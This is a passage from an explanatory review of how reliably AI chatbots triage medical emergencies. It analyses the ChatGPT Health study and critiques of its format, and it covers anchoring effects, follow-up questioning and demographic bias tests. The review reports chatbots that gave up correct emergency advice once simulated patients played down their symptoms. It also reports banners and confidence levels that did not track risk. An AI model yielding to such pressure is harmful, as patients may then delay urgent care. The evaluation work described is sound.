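One of the three anonymous reviewers first objected that the main claim rested on only four emergency vignettes, according to the journal's *Peer Review File*. After the researchers added the textbook emergencies, the reviewer concluded that the tool seemed to do better than the paper had suggested. The reviewer also argued that the 960 responses were not 960 separate tests, because the variations hardly affected the answers. The researchers agreed with both points and added a statement to the paper that other acute conditions remained untested.

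Another reviewer thought people in a true emergency would be more likely to call an ambulance than ask a chatbot. The researchers replied that some would still ask the chatbot, because it is free to use at any hour and accepts urgent questions.

### Which cases count as emergencies

The undertriage rate also depends heavily on which cases the physicians labelled as emergencies. For 12 other scenarios, including appendicitis and internal bleeding, they accepted either C or D, and ChatGPT Health chose C about 73% of the time. If they had required D for all 12, about 70% of 448 responses would have counted as undertriage. If they had accepted C for the asthma attack, ketoacidosis would have been the only emergency left, with 5 misses in 32 responses (16%).

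The symptom-only asthma vignette has the weakest support for its emergency label. The supplement justifies emergency care by citing the patient's raised carbon dioxide, low oxygen and reduced peak flow, but this vignette includes none of those findings. Needing a rescue inhaler four times without full relief may still be reason enough to go to hospital. Without this vignette, the misses fall to 18 of 48, or 37.5%. The tool also missed the fuller asthma case, where the evidence for an emergency is much stronger, 13 times out of 16.

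### The suicide-crisis messages

ChatGPT can show a "Help is available" banner with a link to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. In the original vignettes, a 27-year-old patient says, "I've thought about taking a lot of pills." The banner appeared in all 16 responses to the version that listed only symptoms, but in none of the 16 responses to the version with normal laboratory results. Those results have no bearing on the danger to the patient.

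Ramaswamy and colleagues then tested more patients with suicidal thoughts, for a total of seven scenarios and 224 responses:

| Scenario | Banner shown, fuller version | Banner shown, symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Thoughts of taking pills | 0 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Worsening after antidepressants failed | 16 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Wish not to wake up | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Four other scenarios | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

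The banner appeared in 41 of the 224 responses, or 18%. In the second scenario, it appeared more often when normal test results were included, so those results don't explain the pattern.

The researchers also describe the banner as "paradoxically inverted", meaning it appeared more reliably for patients at lower risk. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, repeated this to Gizmodo. The evidence for an inversion is weak. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses to patients who had thought of a method and 23 of 96 responses to patients who had active suicidal thoughts but no method, and each total comes from a single scenario. In their reply to the reviewers, the researchers wrote that they found no systematic relationship with clinical severity. The finding that the banner appears inconsistently is well supported, and the inconsistency is a serious fault even without an inversion, because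 people in danger can't rely on the banner appearing.

The study counted only the banner, so it doesn't show how often the tool's own text urged patients to get help. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) later examined triage levels instead. In 1,680 trials, which also included less urgent cases, the chatbots undertriaged a psychiatric emergency 23 times. They reported high confidence all 23 times. ChatGPT Health's stated confidence was similarly uninformative in the original study, averaging 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones.

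### Letters against free text

In March 2026, David Fraile Navarro, Farah Magrabi and Enrico Coiera of Macquarie University in Australia argued that the test's format had caused the failures. They wrote 17 new scenarios with the help of language models and gave them to five models. Under the original rules, the models had to choose a letter and could not ask questions, and they were right 63.6% of the time. When they could reply freely to messages written the way a patient would write them, they were right 70.1% of the time.

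The most striking result came from an asthma case that the researchers ran 25 times in each format, with the same medical content:

| Model | Chose emergency care, forced letter | Recommended emergency care, free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

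Three models that recommended emergency care in free-text answers usually chose a less urgent option when they had to answer with a letter. A forced choice can therefore make models appear to miss emergencies, at least for some models and cases.

The same researchers got different results with the original study's prompts. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department for all 16 variants of the symptom-only asthma vignette, even though it had to answer with a letter. When they removed the answer rules, it advised less urgent care in both of its runs. Claude Opus 4.6, which had made no errors on the new asthma case, missed the emergency in 9 of the 16 original asthma variants and 7 of the 16 ketoacidosis variants. ChatGPT Health missed 15 of the same 32 symptom-only prompts, so at least one leading model had much the same problem on these cases.

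The new ketoacidosis scenario was also easier than the original, because the patient had gone three days without insulin, was vomiting and had fruity-smelling breath. The models' perfect score on it is weak evidence that they would recognise the early, milder case that ChatGPT Health sometimes missed.

### A second test with the original cases

The researchers later added a larger study, with Jialei Sheng as a further author. They also softened the title, which had blamed the format and "not model capability", to *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. This time they used all 60 original vignettes in their basic form, without the variations in race, sex, reassurance or access. A language model rewrote each one in a patient's words without adding or removing facts, and a physician checked the results. Six models answered in four formats:

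| Format | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Undertriage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, forced letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, forced letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's wording, free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Models now missed fewer emergencies when forced to answer with a letter than when they answered in free text, the opposite of the first asthma result. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore withdrew their general claim that natural conversation "rescues" triage. Their results agree with AcuityBench, in which all 12 models undertriaged more in conversation than when they had to choose a triage level.

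With the original prompt, eight of 48 answers missed the emergency, all on the symptom-only asthma vignette. The models always recognised ketoacidosis when they had to choose a letter. ChatGPT Health missed one of the four emergency vignettes in their basic form, but it gave only one answer per vignette, which is too few to compare it with the other models.

The models' free-text advice was often safer than a reader would expect from the 50% figure. For the asthma patient, they typically advised same-day care, within hours, at an urgent care centre or emergency department. For the symptom-only ketoacidosis patient, they advised checking glucose and ketones immediately and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check. The scale has no level for same-day care, so the judges put this advice in C, together with advice that a patient could wait two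 days.

Conditional advice is still less safe than a clear instruction to seek emergency care now, because the patient has to understand the conditions, carry out the check correctly and notice any deterioration. The four-level score discards useful detail, but counting every conditional answer as a correct referral would hide the risk that a patient gets one of these steps wrong.

Several weaknesses limit what the second study can show:

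- **Product:** The researchers couldn't test ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in their region. They used other models through the interface that developers use.
- **Judges:** GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 classified the free-text answers, including their own. They disagreed on 11.5% of the answers to the rewritten vignettes, and on 11 of 24 in a sample chosen to include difficult ones.
- **Medical review:** A single physician checked that sample. This physician considered C appropriate and safe for the asthma answer in it, whereas the original three physicians required D.
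- **Separate answers:** The models wrote a new answer for each format. The study therefore can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it.

The choice of model may also explain part of the gap between ChatGPT Health and the models in the replication. In AcuityBench, GPT-5-mini undertriaged about twice as many clear cases as GPT-5.4 when both had to choose a triage level. If a company runs its health product on a smaller model, tests of its best model won't show how safe the product is.

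### Do tidy cases give a lower bound?

Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that ChatGPT Health would probably do no better with real users than with their well-organised vignettes. In an earlier draft, quoted in the *Peer Review File*, they said their error rates were probably "a lower bound". In the published paper, they call the test "conservative", a weaker claim. Both claims assume that real users give poorer information, that this leads to more missed emergencies, and that the tool can't make up for it by asking questions. The lower-bound claim also assumes that the emergencies in the study resemble those real users have.

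Good evidence shows that real users leave out important details. Andrew Bean, who led the randomised trial of chatbots with members of the public, said in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that people don't know what they should tell the model. The vignettes contain details, such as exact durations and counts of inhaler use, that many patients would not think to give.

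It is less clear that missing information leads to more missed emergencies. In ChatGPT Health's results, removing vital signs and test results mostly shifted the tool's recommendations toward more urgent care. Overtriage rose from 34% to 95% at level A and from 12.5% to 31% at level C. Undertriage of emergencies fell from 56% to 47%, although the difference could easily be due to chance. Undertriage rose only at level B, from 3% to 9%.

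The effect probably depends on which facts are missing. Many of the measurements in these vignettes were normal, so leaving them out removed a source of reassurance. Leaving out a warning sign can make a case look less urgent, as may have happened when a participant in Bean's trial didn't mention that a headache had started suddenly.

The strongest objection to the lower-bound claim is that a real user can also answer questions. In the second study by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, 37% of the free-text answers included a direct question to the patient, and 60% made emergency care conditional on information the model didn't have. The original prompt prevented the tool from getting more information before it chose.

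Asking questions would not have solved every problem in the original study, however. The fuller asthma vignette already contains the oxygen, peak flow and carbon dioxide readings that a careful clinician would want, and the tool still missed 13 of 16. With laboratory results added, misses on the ketoacidosis vignette rose from none to five. In these cases the tool had the information it needed but gave the wrong advice. Full conversations did not prevent poor decisions in Bean's trial either, although its models were older.

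The mix of cases is a more basic problem for the lower-bound claim. Even if the tool missed a larger share of emergencies among real users with asthma than in the asthma vignettes, its miss rate across all emergencies could be well below 52%, because many users would have conditions that it recognises more reliably. In the earlier example with five asthma attacks among 100 emergencies, the rate was about 5%.

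The study therefore supports the narrower conclusion that the January version of ChatGPT Health handled this kind of asthma attack badly, and would probably still have done so if the account had been less organised. It doesn't establish a minimum miss rate for the product.

### OpenAI's response and the current product

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study did not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold and was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". More specifically, OpenAI objected that users are meant to add context through follow-up questions instead of relying on a single message, according to DHInsights. The company also said it welcomed independent research and continually updates the model, Pulse Today reported.

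That is a fair criticism of the format, but OpenAI did not offer a better estimate of how many emergencies the tool misses. Its objection also doesn't explain why the tool discounted warning signs already in the message.

Reports also overstated how many people used the product the study tested. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote that it had reached millions of users, and DHInsights put the number at about 40 million a day. OpenAI later described the early version as open to "a limited group of users", so the 40 million figure probably counts people who asked ordinary ChatGPT about their health. Even users with access to the dedicated health space had more than 70% of their health conversations outside it.

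The product has changed considerably since then. In June, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 Instant, the model for free users, was better at recognising when someone may need urgent care and at asking for missing context. Across 3,500 responses, physicians compared its answers with those of older models and other physicians. They found fewer cases in which GPT-5.5 Instant missed warning signs or failed to refer the patient. This is evidence of improvement, but the announcement did not include a sensitivity or undertriage rate for emergencies.

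In July, OpenAI replaced the early version with Health in ChatGPT. Paying users got GPT-5.6 Sol and free users got GPT-5.5 Instant, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health Available to US Adults on Web and iOS*. Neither of OpenAI's two announcements includes results on the disputed vignettes. The January miss rate therefore can't be applied to the current product, and there is no direct evidence that the asthma problem has gone away.

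The closest later evidence is the respiratory test by Xiao and colleagues. By their count, ChatGPT-5.5 undertriaged 4 of 50 high-risk questions, and it identified all the expected warning signs in 44. This is encouraging for breathing problems, but the test used different questions and again allowed only one reply.

A Florida pastor has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's advice delayed his treatment for a blood clot in the lungs and that the company practised medicine without a licence (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, 2026). The allegations are unproven, and one case can't show how common such errors are.

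A more useful test would run the current product on the original cases and many other emergencies, with answers to likely follow-up questions written in advance. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call a test with scripted answers the most important experiment missing from this research.

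## Unusual illness and incomplete or reassuring accounts

The asthma patient in the ChatGPT Health test had a familiar illness and described it precisely, down to the number of inhaler doses. Many honest patients are harder to triage. A heart attack may cause weakness without chest pain. A frightened person may leave out the most important detail, and another may have to describe it in a second language. Someone else may give all the facts and then add that a relative thinks it's nothing. A test should measure these problems separately, because asking more questions can fill in an incomplete account but won't help a tool that misjudges a complete one.

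### When the illness is atypical

An atypical presentation lacks the usual signs of an illness. For example, a frail older person with a serious infection may be confused or fall but have no fever. Triage normally starts from the main complaint, so a misleading complaint can lead the nurse or the tool to assess the wrong problem.

Human triage is also unreliable in these cases. In the studies described earlier, nurses rated some strokes as minor, and rare and multiple illnesses may explain the low sensitivity of triage at one university hospital.

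The complaint recorded at triage can also leave out the symptom that matters. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) describes a test built from 13,538 hospital admissions with chest pain. In 3,052 of them (23%), chest pain appeared only in the discharge note. Some of these patients came in with breathlessness, palpitations or weakness, and a physician recorded their chest pain later. The researchers kept such patients because atypical presentations are most common in women, older people and people with diabetes, so dropping them would have biased the test towards textbook cases. However, they excluded 1,765 admissions without a heart tracing, which may have removed some patients whose heart problem nobody suspected.

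Heerschap and colleagues ran a small stress test on 21 cases of rare or especially dangerous illness, drawn from hospital records. Two of the illnesses are rare: thrombotic thrombocytopenic purpura (TTP), in which small clots form throughout the body, and flare-ups of myasthenia gravis, a muscle weakness that can stop a patient breathing. They ran each case 20 times on both of their tools, GPT-5.2 and the statistical model, and counted a match if the ESI level the tool gave most often was the one in the record.

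| Condition | Cases | GPT-5.2: level matched | GPT-5.2: named the condition first | Statistical model: level matched | Statistical model: named the condition first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTP | 5 | 3 | 6 of 100 runs | 3 | 0 of 100 runs |
| Myasthenia gravis | 4 | 4 | 45 of 80 | 4 | 0 of 80 |
| Stroke | 4 | 3 | 63 of 80 | 4 | 47 of 80 |
| Clot in the lungs | 4 | 1 | 44 of 80 | 1 | 21 of 80 |
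| Heart attack | 4 | 2 | 58 of 80 | 3 | 40 of 80 |

GPT-5.2 was better at naming the illness, but it undertriaged five of the 21 cases, one of them by two levels, while the statistical model undertriaged two. With so few cases, the difference could easily be chance, and GPT-5.2 was clearly the safer tool in the sample of 10,030 visits. The more useful result is that a tool can get the diagnosis right and the triage level wrong, or the reverse. The statistical model never named myasthenia gravis but gave all four patients with it the right level. GPT-5.2 named a lung clot first in more than half of its runs but matched the recorded level in only one of four cases. A test that scores only the diagnosis therefore can't show whether the patient would have been sent to hospital in time.

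These cases test triage of dangerous illness, which isn't quite the same as atypical illness, because a patient with a rare disease may still describe it clearly. The conditions also favoured GPT-5.2. A language model played the patient, and across the study's 40 ordinary vignettes it gave short, direct replies and expressed uncertainty in only 0.8% of its answers.

In the larger sample, both tools did badly on acute neurological complaints. The statistical model undertriaged 58.3% of these patients, and GPT-5.2 undertriaged 26.3%, twice its overall rate. More of the neurological patients were at ESI levels 1 and 2 (84.6%, compared with 60.4% overall), but this doesn't seem to fully explain GPT-5.2's higher rate. Nearly all of its undertriage was at those two levels, where the published figures imply that it undertriaged about 31% of neurological patients and about 22% of all patients. Some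 of the remaining difference may be because the nurses who set the reference levels could see a drooping face or hear slurred speech, and GPT-5.2 could not.

### When the first complaint dominates

Models may be especially likely to misjudge atypical illness if they give too much weight to the start of the conversation. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, using conversations between a nurse and a patient. Language models generated 425 of the conversations from real emergency records, and two emergency clinicians wrote another 50. The researchers showed six models the first four turns, which contain the main complaint, then progressively more of the conversation, and asked for an ESI level at each of five points.

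Given the complete written record, the models agreed moderately well with the recorded triage levels, with quadratic weighted kappas from 0.59 to 0.70. They did worse at every point in the conversations, and did not improve significantly as the conversations went on. Removing the first four turns changed the models' agreement with the recorded levels through to the end of the conversation, while removing later turns made almost no difference. All six models undertriaged level-1 patients at every point.

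The models did not simply overlook the later facts, since they could work out the main complaint from the rest of the conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 also identified more warning signs in the most urgent cases than in the least urgent. But in the four models whose internal probabilities the researchers could read, the probability of the correct triage level fell as the conversation went on. Such a model is prone to misjudge a patient who opens with "I feel weak" and mentions chest pressure ten turns later.

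Three emergency clinicians read 50 of the same conversations and scored between 0.89 and 0.94. The best model scored 0.30. The gap may be smaller with real patients, because the programs that wrote the conversations started from cases with known triage levels and may have made those levels unusually clear to a clinician. The pattern also appeared in the conversations that clinicians wrote, and it persisted when the models reasoned before answering.

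### Vague, incomplete and second-language accounts

The Canadian chart review mentioned earlier found that clinicians also struggle when they have little information. A nurse at the desk can learn more by looking at the patient and asking questions, but a tool that receives one typed message has to request more information, make a recommendation without it, or send the patient to someone else.

*Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* tested six models on 300 informal messages that people had sent to an online doctor service. Twenty-six were emergencies. With worked examples in the prompt, the four leading models labelled this many of the 26 as emergencies:

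| Model | Emergencies recognised (of 26) | Urgent or emergency messages given one of those two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17 (65%) | 87.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16 (62%) | 98.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 15 (58%) | 93.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 (42%) | 87.3% |

They assigned every emergency they missed to the next level down, which calls for a clinician's review within 24 to 48 hours. That is much safer than advice to stay at home, but too slow for a stroke. The choice of cut-off can change the result considerably. GPT-4o-mini caught almost everyone who needed prompt attention, but failed to send ten of the 26 emergencies to hospital.

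The models tested are small or older, and with only 26 emergencies, the estimates are rough. Two researchers who were not clinicians decided the correct triage levels, changing 114 of the 300 labels a language model had first proposed. They also excluded messages shorter than 20 tokens (roughly 15 words), which removed the vaguest accounts even though the test was meant to cover vague accounts.

Deliberately removing information shows the effect of incomplete histories more directly. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Auger and Scott that used 1,000 simulated headache consultations. With complete histories, the models identified bleeds around the brain with 97.5% accuracy. With only 20% of the information, they identified it as insufficient for a decision in only 13.8% of cases, up from 5.2%, and didn't widen their list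 of possible diagnoses. A cautious clinician would widen the list, because a bleed is harder to rule out when the history is less complete.

ChatGPT Health became more cautious without test results, so less information doesn't always mean more undertriage. In the free-text retest of the same cases, however, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* found undertriage concentrated in the accounts that gave only symptoms. Deleting details at random can't show whether missing information increases undertriage, because it removes both alarming and reassuring facts.

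Chatbots can also miss important details because of the language a user writes in. In *SIM-UT*, Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026) tested three WhatsApp health chatbots in India, Kenya and South Africa, using a language model to simulate users with local habits of speech. The Indian chatbot decided who could safely join a breathing exercise programme. With MedGemma, Google's open medical model, it reached the right outcome in every English conversation. In Hindi, or the mixture of Hindi and English that many users type, it consistently missed short phrases that determined eligibility, such as "only for a week" or "the doctor told me to rest". The simulated users also misspelled medicines or knew them only by colour and shape. One common Hindi phrase literally means nausea but can also mean feeling generally unwell, so even a correct translation can mislead.

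### When someone says it is probably nothing

An anchoring statement is a remark that makes a case seem more or less urgent, such as a husband's comment that it's only indigestion. Psychologists have studied the tendency to lean on initial information since the 1970s, and Srirag and colleagues cite research documenting it among emergency physicians. Because reassurance is sometimes informed and correct, a tool should take it into account, but its advice should stay the same when the remark adds no medical information.

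In the ChatGPT Health test, half the variants of each vignette included an anchoring statement. Ramaswamy and colleagues counted shifts in the recommendation for the cases with two acceptable levels. The recommendation shifted in 8 of 240 responses without a statement (3.3%) and 32 of 240 with one (13.3%). Shifts were therefore four times as common with a statement, and the crude odds ratio is about 4.5. The reported odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6) comes from a statistical model that compares answers to the same case.

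The researchers found no such effect in clear cases that needed a doctor within 48 hours. The tool undertriaged in 20 of 112 responses without an anchoring statement and 15 of 112 with one, a difference that could be due to chance.

Most of the shifted answers were also acceptable by the study's own labels. Of the 480 responses to the two-level cases, 462 were within the accepted range, 15 were too urgent and three were not urgent enough, so at most three of the 32 shifts were undertriage. The supplement's count doesn't separate shifts by direction either, and some of the statements were alarming rather than reassuring.

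The effect may still be harmful. For 24 of the 30 vignettes with two accepted levels, those levels were C and D, so a shift from "go to the emergency department now" to "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours" counted as acceptable. That change could matter a great deal for a patient with appendicitis or internal bleeding. Whether it does depends on whether the two levels are equally safe for that patient, which the test can't show because it doesn't follow any patients.

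The clear cases provide limited reassurance. Most of the undertriage came from the asthma attack, which the tool usually missed even without a relative's remark, so adding one could hardly have made that result worse. The four textbook emergencies are better evidence, because the tool caught all of them even in the 64 responses with an anchoring statement. The results fit the idea that a remark matters most when the case is close to the boundary between two levels, where clinicians also disagree.

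A single remark is a mild test, because a worried person may keep pushing. Mittal and colleagues had their simulated users play down symptoms over up to ten exchanges. The chatbots, which ran on ChatGPT, Claude or MedGemma, usually recognised the emergency at first and then withdrew their advice. One told a woman 32 weeks pregnant, whose baby was moving less, that a couple of small movements "can be normal". Another agreed that a child with a recent ear infection, a bad headache and sensitivity to light might be getting better, although these can be signs of meningitis. In Kenya, the chatbot initially kept to its emergency advice in only two of nine such scenarios.

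After the teams rewrote the instructions and fixed the surrounding software, both versions of the Kenyan chatbot maintained their advice in all nine cases. One woman with bleeding at 18 weeks tried six arguments, including that her partner was at work and that spotting is common, and the chatbot told her to go to hospital each time. The South African repair was less complete. The chatbot refused seven times to say that the child could wait until morning, but its most urgent advice was to visit a clinic or pharmacy soon.

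Some faults were outside the language model. The Kenyan software closed a conversation whenever the user wrote something like "thanks", even if an emergency was unresolved, and no change to the model's instructions could fix that. Testers who examine only the model would miss such faults.

The study is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is. The lead authors work for UserTrace, the company behind the testing tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both played the users and judged the conversations, and in Kenya and South Africa a single clinician set the correct levels. The developers also improved the chatbots using failures from the same kind of scenario, so the final round doesn't show that the chatbots would keep to the correct level when a user makes a new argument. A chatbot that never changed its assessment would pass this test perfectly, so a fair test also needs users who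 add a fact that actually makes the case less urgent.

### How a few reassuring accounts can break a limit

Suppose a tool misses 4% of emergencies when patients describe them plainly and 12% when the account includes reassurance. These rates are invented. If s is the share of emergencies told with reassurance, the overall miss rate is

4% × (1 − s) + 12% × s = 4% + 8% × s

The tool breaks a 5% limit once s is more than one in eight.

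| Share told with reassurance | Overall miss rate | Share of all misses that come from these accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| 10% | 4.8% | 25% |
| 12.5% | 5.0% | 30% |
| 25% | 6.0% | 50% |
| 50% | 8.0% | 75% |

A developer who tests only plain accounts would report 4% in every row. In the 10% row, the tool passes even though patients whose accounts include reassurance face three times the risk of other patients. The limit therefore protects the average user but may leave this group unprotected.

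If 30% of emergencies are described with reassurance, a fix has to lower the miss rate in that group from 12% to about 7.3% for the tool to meet the limit overall.

### Whether follow-up questions help

A triage tool can fill the gaps in a vague account only if it asks for what is missing. In *CARE-Bench*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) tested how often models do so. They rebuilt 500 cases from medical dialogues and patients' messages so that each patient revealed information in up to three stages. At each stage a model wrote a reply, and GPT-5.5 classified it as asking for information or as advising self-care, non-urgent care or urgent care.

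The researchers tested 11 models on 269 stages, and at 74 of these the right step was to ask a question. The models did so 19.0% of the time, or 33.5% when the prompt told them to be brief, safe and focused on action. The most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent appointment, in 35% of these replies without the instruction and 42% with it. A patient who gets that recommendation may stop typing before mentioning a symptom that would have changed the advice.

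The 19% may be too low because the benchmark limited replies to 300 tokens. This may have cut short about 14% of the replies written without the instruction, and questions at the end would be lost first. One reply to a person who felt dizzy put its questions last, after self-care advice and a long list of reasons to call an ambulance. Giving emergency warnings before asking questions may be sensible, but a dizzy person has to read a long way through this reply to find out what to do next.

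Models were more accurate at the final stage, when they had all the information. On the public part of the test, average accuracy without the instruction was 46.5% across all stages and 59.2% at the final stage. With the instruction, it was 58.4% across all stages and 73.9% at the final stage, so about a quarter of the final answers were still wrong. Some of the improvement at the final stage reflects its different mix of correct answers, so it doesn't measure the effect of the extra information alone.

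Asking questions is also useless if the answers don't change the decision. Srirag and colleagues let their models choose when to commit to a triage level. Most of the models committed after seeing between a quarter and half of the conversation that followed the main complaint, whereas the clinicians tended to wait longer. Forcing the models to wait would probably not have been enough, because they made poor use of later turns.

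How a tool asks questions seems to matter. According to Sivanathan and colleagues, prompting a model to gather more history lowered diagnostic accuracy by as much as 11.3% in one benchmark. But in a randomised study of 13,917 people, agents that completed a systematic symptom interview before diagnosing did better than agents that let the user lead. Both studies measured diagnosis, so they are only indirect evidence about triage. A fixed list of questions is not enough either. In SAFE-Triage, clinicians scored two tools on 13 measures, and both tools scored lowest on asking enough relevant questions. GPT-5.2 averaged 5.2 out of 6 on this measure, and the tool with preset yes-or-no questions averaged 4.1.

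Follow-up questions are therefore a promising remedy for incomplete accounts, although the evidence that they are needed is stronger than the evidence that they help. They are unlikely to help much with reassuring accounts, because the chatbots in SIM-UT already had the alarming fact when they made their advice less urgent.

### Whether the tool should decline to decide

The tool could also abstain and leave uncertain cases to a person. This requires a way to identify uncertain cases, and the models' stated confidence is a poor one. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, 95.6% of 1,665 confidence ratings were high. Sending every answer with a lower rating to a clinician would have referred about 73 answers, none of them among the 23 undertriaged emergencies.

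Disagreement between two models works somewhat better for deciding which messages a person should review. The study of online messages simulated a system that accepts an answer when two models agree and sends the rest to a person. Depending on the pair, people would have reviewed 32% to 43% of messages. Agreement on self-care was highly reliable, but when two models agreed that a message needed urgent review, they were right only about a quarter of the time. Even the pair that was most accurate when it agreed gave the same wrong answer for about 77 of the 300 messages. Srirag and colleagues found that models agree with one another more than with the correct triage level, so a second model often repeats the first one's mistake.

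The most encouraging result comes from a rule for handling missing information. The Indian chatbot in SIM-UT asked one to three questions about chest pain or medicines. If the answers left the matter unclear, the correct outcome was to refer the user to a clinician. Across 43 scenarios, revised instructions raised accuracy from 86% to 92% and cut unsafe enrolments from four to none. The researchers tested both versions on the same scenarios, so the improvement may be smaller with new users.

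The Indian service could refer people to clinicians. A consumer chatbot may have no clinician available at night, and answering "I can't tell" leaves the patient at home. When such a tool is unsure, it has to recommend a specific level of care. The threshold formula still applies. If a missed emergency is counted as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, a patient whose chance of an emergency remains above 5% after the questions should go to hospital.

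### What a test set has to include

In the most informative design, researchers describe the same emergency in several ways: plainly, without its most important warning sign, in the patient's second language, and with a relative's reassurance. They can then run each version repeatedly to distinguish the effect of the account from chance. Atypical illness needs separate cases, because rewording the account of a typical heart attack does not create a case in which the patient had no chest pain. Researchers can find atypical cases by searching records for the final diagnosis instead of the complaint at triage.

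Testers need enough emergencies in each group to estimate its miss rate. If the groups contain separate cases, testers need about 180 emergencies in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 12% and 4%. If one in ten accounts included reassurance, a random sample of 200 emergencies would contain only 20 reassuring accounts, with two or three expected misses. Testers should therefore include additional difficult accounts, publish the miss rate for each kind, and calculate the overall rate by weighting each kind by its measured share of real conversations.

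Those shares have to come from unedited and unfiltered conversations. Filters that drop short messages, unclear histories or mixed languages remove the patients these tests are meant to protect. Tests should also include non-emergencies described in the same ways, including some in which the reassurance is correct. Otherwise, a tool could score perfectly by sending every vague or hesitant person to hospital.

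## Irrelevant details, exaggeration and deliberate manipulation

A language model can assign a different triage level even when the illness is the same. The level can change with a patient's first name, insurance or number of past visits, which often have nothing to do with the illness. It can also change if a patient exaggerates their symptoms or someone tampers with a document the tool reads.

### The paired test

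Researchers test whether a detail affects a tool by giving the tool the same case twice and changing only that detail, for example from "59-year-old woman" to "59-year-old man". They repeat this for many cases and count the pairs that get different triage levels.

Some of those pairs would have differed anyway. Halıcı, Cesur and Çelik (2026), in *Subgroup Differences in Agreement Between an Algorithm Guided Large Language Model*, gave ChatGPT the same details of 500 emergency visits twice, and about 16 (3.2%) moved between urgent and non-urgent. If 5% of these answers had differed after the patient's sex was swapped, only about two percentage points could be attributed to the swap.

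The direction of the changes matters as well as their number. Accidental changes should favour men and women about equally. A tool that changes its answer in 10% of pairs, half in each direction, is erratic. If it gives the woman the less urgent level in 8% of pairs and the man in 2%, it also puts women at a net disadvantage of six percentage points.

Comparing real groups of patients is no substitute for a paired test, because the groups can differ in urgency. Staff rated 42% of patients aged 65 or over as urgent, but only 9% of those under 45, so ChatGPT had many more chances to underrate the older group. It rated 18.1% of the older patients as less urgent than staff had, compared with 5.4% of the younger ones, which on its own would suggest a bias against older people. Among urgent patients, however, its sensitivity was higher for the older group (63.5%) than for the younger (58.7%).

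A paired test measures consistency, not correctness. A tool that assigns level 1 to everybody would pass it perfectly.

### EQUITRIAGE

*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) ran the test on 9,346 pairs of written cases built from visits to a Boston hospital. The cases in each pair differed in the patient's sex and first name, with both names typical of the patient's racial group. Five models assigned ESI levels under four different prompts, producing 374,275 answers. The sample deliberately included many patients at the rarer levels, so its error rates don't apply to an emergency department's usual mix of patients.

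The results come from the standard prompt, except those in the fifth column, which come from a prompt that left out the name, sex and age. The last column is the number of pairs in which the woman got the less urgent level divided by the number in which the man did.

| Model | Exact agreement with nurses | Weighted kappa | Pairs with different levels | The same, details removed | Women to men rated less urgent |
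|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.3% | 0.60 | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.4% | 0.54 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35.0% | 0.50 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 37.4% | 0.46 | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 35.2% | 0.44 | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

All five models assigned level 1 far too rarely. Gemini, the most accurate, assigned it to 1.6% of cases, while nurses had assigned it to 16.8%. Gemini put 78% of the true level-1 cases in level 2. GPT-5.2 made the same kind of error in SAFE-Triage.

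Young and Matthews conclude that all five models respond to sex more than chance would explain. The evidence is uneven because they repeated identical cases only with Gemini, which changed its answer in 2 of 499. The fifth column provides a rough check on the other four models. Without the name, sex and age, the two texts in a pair should be identical or nearly identical, so any remaining difference in a model's answers is probably due to chance. Subtracting that difference leaves about 11 points for Gemini, five for GPT-4.1 Nano and nothing for the other three. Nemotron gave different triage levels to most pairs of apparently identical texts, which makes it unfit for triage whether or not it responds to sex.

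Subtraction would miss the bias in DeepSeek, the strongest of the five models, because its total hardly changed when the details were removed. With the details present, the woman got the less urgent level more than twice as often as the man, but the ratio was exactly 1 when they were removed. Including the patient's sex seems to have shifted this erratic model's answers in one direction without making them change more often.

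The ratios also make the bias look larger than it is. DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in about 8.2% of pairs and the man less urgent in about 3.8%, a net disadvantage of 4.4 points for women. The net disadvantage was 1.7 points for women with Gemini and 1.8 points for men with Nemotron. These figures count every change of level, including changes between levels 4 and 5, which mostly concern workload.

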